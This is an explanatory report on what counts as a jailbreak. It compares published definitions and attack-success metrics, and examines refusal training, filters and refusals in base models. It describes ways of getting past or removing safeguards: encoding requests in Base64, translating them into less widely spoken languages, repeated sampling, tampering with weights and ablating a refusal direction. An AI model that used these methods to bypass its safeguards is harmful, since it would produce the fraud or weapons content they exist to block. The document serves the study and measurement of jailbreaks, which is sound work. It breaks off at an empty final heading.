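# What counts as a jailbreak when safeguards were never trained in

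## What safeguards can a language model have, and how are attacks on them counted?

A jailbreak is usually an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards forbid. A safeguard is anything a developer or operator adds, inside the model or around it, to stop harmful outputs. Researchers test models by writing many such inputs, or generating them with software, and reporting the share that work. This definition of a jailbreak fits a commercial chatbot that refuses a dangerous request and then answers it after some rewording, but it fits other language models less well because some have few safeguards and some may have none.

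Suppose someone asks three systems for a script that would talk pensioners out of their savings over the phone, and all three eventually produce the same script, word for word. The first is a base model, trained only to predict text, and it produces the script immediately. The second is a chat model that anyone can download, whose developer trained it to decline such requests. It declines at first, then produces the script when the person rewords the request. The third runs on a company's servers behind a filter, and the person has to reword the request several times to get past both the filter and the model's own training. Which of these counts as a jailbreak?

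Most people would call the third case a jailbreak, and probably the second. In the first, the person simply asked. But a test that records only the final text counts all three as successes.

### A word borrowed from phones

The word "jailbreak" came to AI from consumer electronics, mainly from the iPhone. Apple's firmware checked every application before running it, so owners could install only what Apple had approved for its store. Some owners bypassed the check. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010) gives "jailbreaking" as the colloquial name for this and exempts it from the federal ban on circumventing access controls, provided the owner only wants to run lawfully obtained applications. The term may be older, since some Unix systems had "jails" that confined a program to one part of the file system, and breaking out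 of one gave access to the rest.

A phone can be jailbroken only if it has a restriction to begin with. Someone who installs whatever they like on a handset with no approval check has not jailbroken it. The comparison with chatbots is also loose because phone owners typically changed the software on the device, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot typically changes only the request and leaves the model unchanged.

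### How a model learns to answer, and to refuse

A developer first pretrains a model by running enormous quantities of text through a neural network and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of this process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained on 100 billion more of selected material such as mathematics and code, then on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they could handle.

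A base model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, and may follow one question with five more. Instruction tuning trains it to answer. The Olmo developers showed the base model example requests with good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewarded it for answers that passed a check. But they had also deliberately included instruction data in the second round of base training, so the base model had already been trained on the request-and-answer format before instruction tuning began.

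Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers often run it alongside instruction tuning, but the two use different examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a list of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data in which safety is a separate category. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the roughly 2.1 million examples, or about half a percent. A developer could leave out the safety category and still produce an assistant that writes code and follows instructions.

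Several early chat models came close to having no trained safeguards. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that several popular instruction-tuned models were highly unsafe, and pointed out that a perfectly helpful model will also help with malicious requests. Mixing just 3% safety examples, a few hundred demonstrations, into the training data made a LLaMA model substantially safer. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained base models on two separate sets of data, 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. The Llama-3.1-8B version trained on ordinary refusals complied with only 2% of the plainly worded harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection.

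Developers can also add safety training after instruction tuning. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) further trained the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on refusals, benign answers and general instructions. The model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests in many languages fell from 15.9% to 1.7%, but its rate of refusing harmless requests with nearly the same wording rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. A further round of preference training reversed most of that increase.

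In this report, an unaligned model is one that can follow instructions but has little or no tendency to refuse harmful ones. A helpful-only model is an unaligned model that a developer made on purpose, usually for testing.

Safety training doesn't always teach a model to refuse. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that focuses on whether the output is safe rather than on whether to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls this safe-completion training. Kim and Kim tried something similar on a small scale by cutting "I'm sorry, but I cannot" from their safety examples and keeping only the explanation of what was wrong with the request. When asked how to blow up a house, the resulting model warned that doing so is illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. Its compliance rate on AdvBench was still 2%.

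### Safeguards around the model

All of the training above changes the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also add system-level safeguards, which work outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, and checks on accounts. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting on open models.

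Users of a closed model never hold its weights. They reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and every request passes through any filters the developer has installed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer's filters do not come with the download, and the developer cannot take the model back. Anyone who hosts the model can add their own filters.

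Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but whoever holds the weights can change them. Removing a model's refusals used to take time and deep expertise, but the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that it had become much easier within a few months. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by a Canadian university and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could tamper with all of them.

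Some developers therefore look to the training data. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes early research on filtering that data, meant to keep dangerous material from the model, as one way to make guardrails more tamper-proof. An attacker who removes the refusals of a model trained on filtered data may still get little dangerous information from it.

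### What can happen to a request

For a given harmful request, a system's safeguards can be in one of four states. In another case, a safeguard seems to be at work, but there may not be one.

| State | The request put plainly | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Gets a harmful answer | Nothing more | Harmful answer |
| Circumvented | Stopped | Alters the request | Harmful answer |
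| Removed | Stopped originally, answered now | Changes the weights or the surrounding system | Harmful answer |
| Holding | Stopped | Alters the request | Still stopped |
| No capability | Gets no usable answer | Alters the request | Still no usable answer |

In the phone script example, the base model had no safeguard. The person circumvented refusal training in the downloaded chat model, and both refusal training and a filter in the hosted one. If the person had instead downloaded a copy of the chat model with its refusals already removed, it would have written the script at once, just as the base model did. The exchange alone would not show whether that copy had ever had a safeguard; that would require knowing the model's history.

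These states apply to individual requests, so a single model can be in several of them at once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model. A language model that scored the responses classified 12 of them as harmful. Vicuna had no safeguard against those 12 requests, but it had at least some safeguard against the other 38 that an attack could defeat. Llama 2-7B answered none of the same 50 requests.

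Lack of capability fits awkwardly among the safeguards in the table. A small model that produces a useless recipe for a dangerous chemical has not refused, and no safeguard has acted, but the attacker gains no more than if a filter had blocked the answer. Models can also decline because they do not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats the two kinds of refusal as separate skills and teaches them from separate data. A short apology from a chatbot could come from either kind of training. Teaching the safety refusals first and the knowledge refusals second badly reduced the models' general ability, while the reverse order preserved it.

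Data filtering makes this row even less clear-cut, because developers use it to keep a model from gaining a capability. It counts as a safeguard because its purpose is to stop harmful outputs, but rewording a request cannot bring out knowledge the model never acquired.

### Producing an attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, or ASR. They collect a set of harmful requests and alter each one, for instance by translating it, setting it in a story, adding persuasive language or using a program to search for wording that works. They then send the altered requests to the model. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The ASR is the fraction of responses marked as successes.

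Many attacks get several tries at each request. In that case a common convention is to count the request as a success if any one of the tries works. Nguyen and colleagues write this as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some try } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big]$$

where *n* is the number of requests, *K* the most tries allowed, *q* a request, *y* the model's response to one try, and *J* the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The bracket is worth 1 if at least one try succeeded and 0 otherwise. The number of tries matters a great deal. An attack with a 1% chance of working each time, independently, has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries.

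The choice of judge matters just as much, and Nguyen and colleagues compared three. The simplest was a keyword rule that counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This rule could easily misclassify responses from a model like the one Kim and Kim trained, which explains the danger without ever saying it cannot help. Another judge was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, which counted a response as a success if its risk score was above 0.5.

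The remaining judge was a language model, Qwen3-30B, following a published set of scoring instructions called StrongREJECT. It scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, and under the published method the score is (*s* + *c* − 2)/8. An attack succeeds if the score is above 0.5. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625 and counts as a success, while an answer rated 3 on both scores exactly 0.5 and does not. This judge comes much closer to measuring what most people care about, which is whether the attacker got anything usable. On one family of attacks, translation into less widely spoken languages, the average ASR was 2.7% with this judge and 96.0% with the keyword rule.

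The five steps do not require sending the original request first. Nguyen and colleagues did, and found that Vicuna answered 12 of the 50 requests without any attack, by the Qwen3 judge's count. The share of direct requests that get a harmful answer is the direct compliance rate, and papers do not always separate it from the ASR. Neuwinger and colleagues define the ASR as the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe, compliant answer, and they report it for unmodified English requests as well as translated ones. In one of their test sets, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an ASR of 13.0% on the unmodified requests, even though these involve no attack in the ordinary sense.

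The same direct request can give different results each time, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also asked Llama 2-7B each of the 50 requests 100 times without changing the wording. The Qwen3 judge had found no successes with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 50%, though some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. It is hard to say which row of the table this result belongs in, because the safeguard was there and nobody altered the request.

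In an older study, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested direct requests when selecting its prompts. It generated a large set of harmful prompts and kept only the 317 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when asked directly, so an attack that got an on-topic answer to one of them had overcome a refusal. It also used a third label, "unclear", for responses that misunderstood the altered prompt or went off topic, such as explaining bath bombs to someone who had asked about bombs.

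## Do published definitions of a jailbreak apply to a model with no safeguards?

Most published definitions do not apply, because they describe an attack on a model that somebody has already tried to make safe. A base model that answers a plain request falls outside them. A few definitions depend only on the model's output, so they apply to any model. Definitions also differ in whether they cover some more ordinary systems, such as a model whose only protection is a filter.

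### What the definitions require

Wei and colleagues define "restricted behaviors" as those that developers have trained a model to avoid, such as helping with crime or leaking personal information. In a jailbreak attack, someone modifies a request for such behavior to try to get an on-topic answer. The attacker works through a chat interface and cannot see the weights, change the operator's standing instructions or edit earlier messages. A model without safety training has no restricted behaviors, so no prompt can jailbreak it under this definition.

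Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses, define a jailbreak as a procedure that aims to make a "safety-aligned" model violate its safety policies. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it. The attack succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Judge}\big(M_a(T(P_{\text{harm}})),\ P_{\text{harm}}\big) = \text{true}$$

where *P*<sub>harm</sub> is the original request, *T* the transformation and *M*<sub>a</sub> the aligned model. The judge compares the response with the original request because the altered one may look nothing like it. But the formula does not include the model's response to the original request. A researcher could apply it to a model that would have answered anyway and record a success, even though the definition in words excludes that case. *CCFC* (2025), which proposes a defense, has the same gap. It describes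 an instruction that would normally trigger safety mechanisms, then scores the attack only on how likely the output is to violate policy.

A draft update to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines jailbreaking more loosely. It describes prompt injection as input that produces unintended outputs by "circumventing limitations, constraints, or filters imposed on the AI system through its design". When the input comes from a user, the draft calls this jailbreaking, and adds that the system does something its developers did not intend. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) took their concept of a jailbreak from this draft in *AILuminate Security*, which introduced a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that builds tests for AI systems. They narrow the definition to user input intended to circumvent safety constraints and bring out "otherwise restricted behaviors".

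The ISO/IEC wording may still change. Voting on the draft closed in November 2025, and the catalog entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) lists March 2027 as the publication date of the European version. The same draft defines "safety alignment" as work to implement safeguards within an AI system and its use. If Xu and colleagues use "safety-aligned" in this sense, their "safety-aligned model" has safeguards by definition.

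MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, defines a jailbreak as getting a model to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviors or guardrails so that it produces outputs it is "intended to withhold". An attacker can do this with prompts or by modifying the weights or safety mechanisms. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model, so the two differ on whether someone who trains away a model's refusals has jailbroken it.

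Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the broadest of these definitions in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an attack as a transformation of a harmful request and explicitly allow the identity transformation, which leaves the request unchanged. They also let the attacker change the system's settings, such as how randomly the model picks its words, as some published attacks do. One method they examine runs the request under 49 settings without rewording it, collects eight responses from each and picks the most promising of the 392. An attack succeeds if the response meets the evaluator's criteria for undesirable behavior. Their subject is how to compare success rates, though, and they may not have meant to take a position on whether asking plainly is jailbreaking.

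Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, also define a successful jailbreak without mentioning what the plain request would have done, counting any malicious prompt that gets a malicious output. In their own experiment, which translated three known attacks into Tamil, they used a stricter test and counted a model as jailbroken only if it had at least partly understood the prompt and had bypassed its safety guidelines. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, is looser than any of these. It describes the jailbreak problem as "generating incorrect or inappropriate outputs", which would include a base model getting a date wrong.

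These definitions use four criteria, often in combination. A policy criterion defines a jailbreak as an output that breaks a rule about what the system may produce. A mechanism criterion requires that a safeguard existed and that the attacker defeated it. An intention criterion requires that the output go against what the developer intended. A counterfactual criterion requires that the plain request fail and the altered one succeed.

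### Five cases

The table shows which of five cases each definition counts as a jailbreak. In each case, a model writes the earlier example's phone script for defrauding pensioners. A base model writes it when asked plainly, and so does an instruction-tuned model whose developer left out refusal training. A refusal-trained model declines the plain request but writes the script after some rewording. The fourth model has no refusal training but sits behind a filter, which blocks the plain request but misses a reworded one. The fifth is a company's chatbot that has refusal training but writes the script nearly every time anyone asks plainly, although the company's policy forbids it.

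| Definition and its criteria | Base model, plain request | Instruction-tuned only, plain request | Refusal-trained, reworded request | Outside filter only, reworded request | Company chatbot, plain request forbidden by policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (mechanism) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues (policy, counterfactual) | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Goel and colleagues, quoting the ISO/IEC draft (mechanism, intention) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
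| MITRE (mechanism, intention) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Chouldechova and colleagues (policy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" verdicts in the bottom row assume that the evaluator counts a fraud script as undesirable, which almost any evaluator would.

The definitions disagree about whether getting past a filter around a model with no safety training is a jailbreak, for reasons that look accidental. Wei and colleagues mention filters among the safety mechanisms that companies use, but they were studying why safety training fails, and their definition covers only behaviors that training discourages. Xu and colleagues list filters among the defenses, but they define a jailbreak by what an aligned model would refuse, and a filter doesn't change the model. The ISO/IEC draft names filters explicitly. Most people would say that someone who got past the filter had jailbroken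 the system, so a definition that excludes this case is probably too narrow.

The company chatbot is harder to classify. Its developers presumably did not intend it to write fraud scripts, which satisfies part of the ISO/IEC wording, but the user did not circumvent anything, because the request triggered no safeguard. MITRE's word "ignore" might cover a chatbot that disregards its training when asked a plain question, but MITRE lists adversarial prompting and modification of the model as the means, and a plain question is neither.

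### Policies can be clear, vague or missing

A broken rule is evidence of a bad output, but not necessarily of an attack. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) separated the rule from its enforcement. They defined an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple". Although this rule is very clear, existing defenses based on fine-tuning or input processing failed to enforce it. A base model would break the same rule whenever it described an eggplant as purple, with no attacker or defense involved.

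Real policies are much less clear. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study, each written to violate one of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. For the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly allowed in two. The adult content category included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The earlier study had reported that 80% or more of the plain requests succeeded in some categories, including adult content. A policy criterion would count all of these successes as jailbreaks, even though many were just answers to ordinary questions.

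Usage policies are also usually written for customers. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) uses a mechanism criterion, defining jailbreaking as circumventing the safety and moderation features that a model's creators have placed on it. But it takes its list of prohibited scenarios from OpenAI's usage policies and assumes that ChatGPT may not give a meaningful answer in any of them. A rule against using a service for fraud does not settle whether the model may explain a common phone scam to someone whose mother has just received a strange call.

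A base model released without terms of use may have no policy. An evaluator can supply one, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating the success criteria precisely. Precise criteria make a test easier to interpret, but laboratories that supply different policies could still disagree about whether the same sentence from the same model is a jailbreak.

### What the developer and the user intended

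The phrase "something its developers did not intend" is far too broad to define a jailbreak by itself. It would include a model getting sums wrong, or a bank's support chatbot writing sonnets, which the bank probably did not intend. The ISO/IEC draft avoids this problem by also requiring the user to circumvent a limit.

The phrase could mean that the developer intended the model not to write fraud scripts, for example, or only that the developer never thought about them. These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about a model without safeguards. MITRE's "intended to withhold" fits the first, stronger reading, because it requires that someone wanted the output withheld. A helpful-only model cannot be jailbroken on either reading, because its developer wants it to answer. Instruction-tuned models are harder to classify. The developers of the early chat models that Bianchi and colleagues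 found to be highly unsafe may have cared about safety but not got round to it, or may have left it to whoever used the model next, and an outsider can rarely tell which. There may also be several developers whose intentions matter, since one company can train a base model, another can tune it and a third can host it.

Goel and colleagues' narrower definition depends on the user's intention instead. Suppose a chatbot has had little refusal training in Tamil. One person asks it a harmful question in Tamil because that is the language they speak, and another translates the same question into Tamil because the English version failed. The two messages could be identical, but only the second person meant to circumvent anything. Benchmark designers can avoid this problem because they choose the attacks themselves, but anyone studying real conversations usually has to guess what the user intended.

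A user can also intend to circumvent a safety constraint that doesn't exist. People copy jailbreak prompts from the internet and paste them into whatever model they have, including models that would have answered without them. Goel and colleagues' definition excludes this case only because it also requires the behavior to be "otherwise restricted".

### When a safeguard fails and when it never applied

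The mechanism criterion is closest to the original meaning of jailbreaking a phone. Of the five cases, only the refusal-trained model and the filtered one count as jailbroken under it. But applying it requires knowing what a safeguard covers.

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and both assume the model has had safety training. In the first, competing objectives, the attacker writes a prompt that sets the model's training to follow instructions, or to continue text plausibly, against its training to refuse. The safety training covers the request but is overridden. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. Claude v1.3 refused a plain request but answered the same request when it was encoded in Base64, which turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. Large models probably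 learn to read Base64 during pretraining, and Wei and colleagues think the safety training likely included nothing like it.

If they are right, nobody had trained the model to refuse encoded requests, and one could say that the safeguard was absent rather than circumvented. Which description fits depends on whether a request is identified by its meaning or by its form. Wei and colleagues go by meaning. They treat helping with the crime as the restricted behavior, and the encoded prompt as a modified version of a request for that help. This seems the better choice, because if every new encoding or unusual language counted as a separate request with no safeguard of its own, the definition would exclude a large share of what people call jailbreaking.

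If requests with the same meaning count as the same request, then an encoded request is compared with its plain version. Because the model refused the same question in ordinary English, we can reasonably say that a safeguard existed and the encoding got past it.

### What the plain request would have done

An evaluator can test the counterfactual criterion without seeing the weights, the filters or the developer's plans, by sending the plain request and the altered one and comparing the responses. However, the model may respond differently the next time it receives either request.

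Let *p*(*P*) be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to the plain request *P* on a single try, and *p*(*P*′) the same probability for the altered request. The criterion then becomes

$$p(P)\ \text{is low} \quad\text{and}\quad p(P')\ \text{is high}$$

and somebody has to decide what counts as low. A model that refuses a request 98% of the time would normally refuse it, by any ordinary use of the word. Yet repeated tries can still bring out a harmful answer, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a larger effect when they sent the 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the model set to choose words very randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with a single response to each request. The words "would normally refuse" can therefore be true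 of one try and misleading about fifty.

The model's settings also affect how often a request succeeds. In a related experiment with 100 other requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that more random word choice made success less likely for many requests but raised the chance for others from zero to slightly above it. A counterfactual definition should therefore state the number of tries and the settings, and hold both fixed when comparing the plain request with the altered one.

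Even then, probabilities cannot settle every individual case. If an attack raises the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 6%, a thousand tries would produce about 60 harmful answers, compared with about 20 from the plain request. But nobody could say for certain whether the attack caused any particular one of those 60.

A base model with no safeguards may fail to answer a plain request for a fraud script but produce one when the same request is presented as the opening lines of a document. If a definition requires only that an altered prompt succeed where the plain one failed, this would count as a jailbreak, even though the person just found a format the model could use.

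The obvious way to fix the counterfactual criterion is to require that a safeguard refuse or block the plain request, as Xu and colleagues do for refusals. The criterion then classifies the five cases the same way as the mechanism criterion, but applying it depends on recognizing a refusal, which is not always simple. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 understood none of the Tamil prompts, but it still declined one of them, saying it could not create a fake AI profile, which nobody had asked it to do.

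### Is there a hidden model to set free?

*Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "jailbreaking" wrongly implies that a clever prompt releases a true character locked up behind the polite one. The post considers this a misunderstanding of how language models work. A model trained on internet text can produce careful, kind, racist and dangerous writing because its training text contained all of these. Training ChatGPT on human feedback made the safe, law-abiding assistant a large and stable region among the many characters the model can produce. A jailbreak prompt moves the model outside that region, where the character that appears is "in no way more “true” than previous one".

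One reader replied that people use the word as they do for phones, and that it fits well. The author disagreed, because the prompt doesn't change the weights and so unlocks nothing, and because the new character has its own limitations. For example, a chatbot persuaded to talk like a mobster is probably a bad source of advice on breastfeeding. The reader answered that a jailbroken iPhone has drawbacks too, such as trouble getting warranty repairs.

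Another reader agreed with the post and called talk of a "jailbroken" state a category error, since the model is the same before and after. This reader preferred "misaligned", arguing that a researcher who gets a hostile reply from Bing Chat has shown that it was "not friendly below the surface level". That brings back much of what the post argued against. If the same weights produce both the friendly character and the hostile one, it is unclear why the hostile one should be the one underneath.

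A purely counterfactual definition avoids the objection because it compares one unchanged model's responses to two inputs and doesn't depend on which response is more genuine. It does treat the plain request as the standard case, but only because users usually ask for things plainly. The post's own account, in which the plain request keeps the model within the assistant's region and the altered one takes it outside, also fits this definition.

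A definition can require a refusal without implying that the model has a hidden character, provided that "safeguard" means a trained tendency or a filter. Wei and colleagues write of eliciting unsafe capabilities, which assumes only that a model can still produce text that its safety training discourages. MITRE's word "withhold" comes a little closer to suggesting that something is held back inside the model, though it could equally describe a filter.

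A jailbroken chat model still answers the question, often in whatever role the attacker has given it, and it can do that because of its instruction tuning. It usually does not go back to behaving like a base model, so the objection is useful against the idea that a jailbreak frees a base model from refusal training.

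## Do base models really have no safeguards?

The base model in the phone script example wrote the script as soon as someone asked. Real base models sometimes do that, but they also refuse surprisingly often, even without refusal training. Some developers now build safeguards into pretraining, so a base model can have them before any chat training starts.

### Refusals before chat training

Researchers commonly assumed that a model learns to refuse only when its developer turns it into a chat assistant. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too* by sending 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat version of each. The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests,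 so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This rule probably missed some refusals that were worded differently, so they also read responses as a check. They later learned that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B. The post's main contribution was to examine what happens inside the models.

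Because a base model only continues text, the researchers had to present each instruction as part of a conversation. Qwen's base model handled the same layout as its chat version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so they changed the labels slightly. For LLaMA 1, they kept the user and assistant labels but left out the opening description of a helpful assistant that its chat version normally receives, because they thought it would give the base model too many hints. Every layout still indicated that an assistant would speak next. Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's output, and the researchers warned against reading much into the exact rates.

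### What happens inside the models

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Kissane and colleagues averaged the activations for the harmful and harmless instructions in 32 pairs, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Earlier work had found that a direction of this kind controls refusals in chat models. Adding the refusal direction to the activations is called steering, and removing it is called ablation.

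When researchers added the refusal direction to the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, the models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too, even when the direction came from the chat version. When they removed it, the models almost stopped refusing. For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base models already had.

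LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Its developers collected all of its web text before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, yet the base model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, the chat model built from it, were long and moralizing. Steering the base model with its own refusal direction often produced an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it does not understand or cannot help. Ablation did not stop it from refusing. The lack of ChatGPT transcripts in its training text could explain these differences, but LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction, and results from a single older model are not enough to separate the two explanations.

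### Were these really base models?

Some readers of the post doubted that the base models had no safeguards. One suspected that the developers had fine-tuned the models for safety before releasing them. Another cited the developers' own reports. Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining data, and had also mixed in instruction data. This reader suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had filtered their pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances".

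A third reader replied that these models had still learned by predicting the next word. Nobody disputed that, but they disagreed over whether the words came from the internet, since synthetic text and private instruction data do not. Both sides have a point, because "base model" describes how a developer trained a model much more than what text it was trained on. Olmo 3's developers also put instruction data into base training, and a model trained on thousands of written-out refusals would still have learned only to predict text. Kissane and colleagues accepted the criticism and added it to their list of limitations.

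This suspicion applies much less to LLaMA 1 and to Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset. Someone in the discussion found that Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant layout. Adding Vicuna's opening description, which contains the phrase "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and nothing about refusing, raised that to 100%.

Many of these refusals were of the incompetent kind, and in the plain layout Pythia often produced nonsense. There is no matching figure for harmless requests, so the description may have made a weak model decline almost anything. Even so, one sentence of description raised the refusal rate from 13% to 100% without changing the weights, so we can learn very little about a base model from a single refusal rate.

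### A search for refusal circuits

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *SafeEvo*. On harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection, Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35% and Mistral-7B refused 16%. They describe all three models as pretrained-only, but the 16% comes from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which they chose because the base version did not reliably follow the request format.

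Refusal rates were higher on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, at 55%, 61% and 36%. The instruction-tuned model refused least on both collections. Instruction tuning does not always include refusal training. The two real base models also distinguished well between harmful and benign requests. Of 250 benign requests from XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, Llama refused 0.8% and Qwen 5.2%.

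Yu and colleagues then looked for a "refusal circuit", a small set of neurons that could produce refusals without the rest. Their search selected less than 1% of the candidate neurons in each model. The models refused every BeaverTails request in the test when only the selected neurons were active, and none when only those neurons were switched off. On HarmBench, the researchers also switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

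| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit switched off | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refused | 55.3% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answer | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refused | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful answer | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refused | 35.8% | 0.6% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Harmful answer | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

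The Llama result is fairly convincing, because random damage barely changed the share of harmful answers while switching off the circuit nearly doubled it. The Qwen result is less clear, because random damage removed more than half of the model's refusals and nearly doubled its harmful answers, so its refusals may just be fragile.

The search method is also a problem. It rewarded the selected neurons for producing refusals and the remaining ones for producing compliance, so it may have partly created the split it was meant to find. Repeated searches on a single model found circuits that overlapped by only 26%, each able to produce refusals without the others. If a model has several such circuits, it is a little puzzling that switching off one removed nearly every refusal.

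The two measures in the table can also overlap. For the intact Llama model, 88 of the 159 responses counted as refusals and 77 as harmful answers, so at least six counted as both. The refusal check covered only the first 150 characters, so presumably the model sometimes apologized and then answered anyway.

Base models can differ greatly in how often they give harmful answers. On AdvBench, the base Qwen model gave harmful answers to 7.5% of plain requests and the base Llama model to 52.9%. Qwen's rate is not far from the 2% that Kim and Kim got by training a Llama model on refusals, although the two studies may have judged answers differently.

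### Why would a base model refuse?

One possible reason base models refuse is that their training data contains chatbot text. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems, including refusals, and developers have collected them along with other training text. This explanation fits the Qwen and Gemma base models, since many of their refusals read like a chat model's. But it cannot explain why LLaMA 1 and Pythia refuse, because their training text is too old. The models in *SafeEvo* do not help settle the question, since they all came out after ChatGPT.

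Filtered and synthetic data could have a similar effect. If a developer removes documents that answer dangerous questions, a larger share of the remaining responses to such questions will be refusals. The reader who proposed this withdrew it as a general explanation after considering LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and chatbot text together could explain why newer base models refuse so eloquently.

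Base models may also refuse because they are predicting what a particular character would say. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes pretraining as giving models the ability to play characters, an idea Anthropic credits to several writers going back to 2022. If a prompt indicates that an assistant is about to speak, the model predicts an assistant's reply, and most assistants, human or fictional, would not help a stranger rob a pensioner. One reader of the post suggested that a base model would expect a "henchman" to have far fewer scruples, which would be easy to test by changing only the label.

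Only character prediction, of these explanations, accounts for Pythia's jump from 13% to 100%, since the training data stayed the same and only the description of the speaker changed. Another reader doubted that a refusal is the obvious continuation. A co-author of the post replied that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. This would explain the incompetent refusals, but it does not easily explain why base models refused 48% of harmful requests and only 3% of harmless ones, unless the harmless ones were easier to answer.

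The explanations are compatible, because chatbot transcripts also show a model how assistants talk. Predicting what an assistant character would say probably explains why base models refuse at all, and training on chatbot text probably explains why the newer ones refuse so fluently.

### Safeguards built into pretraining

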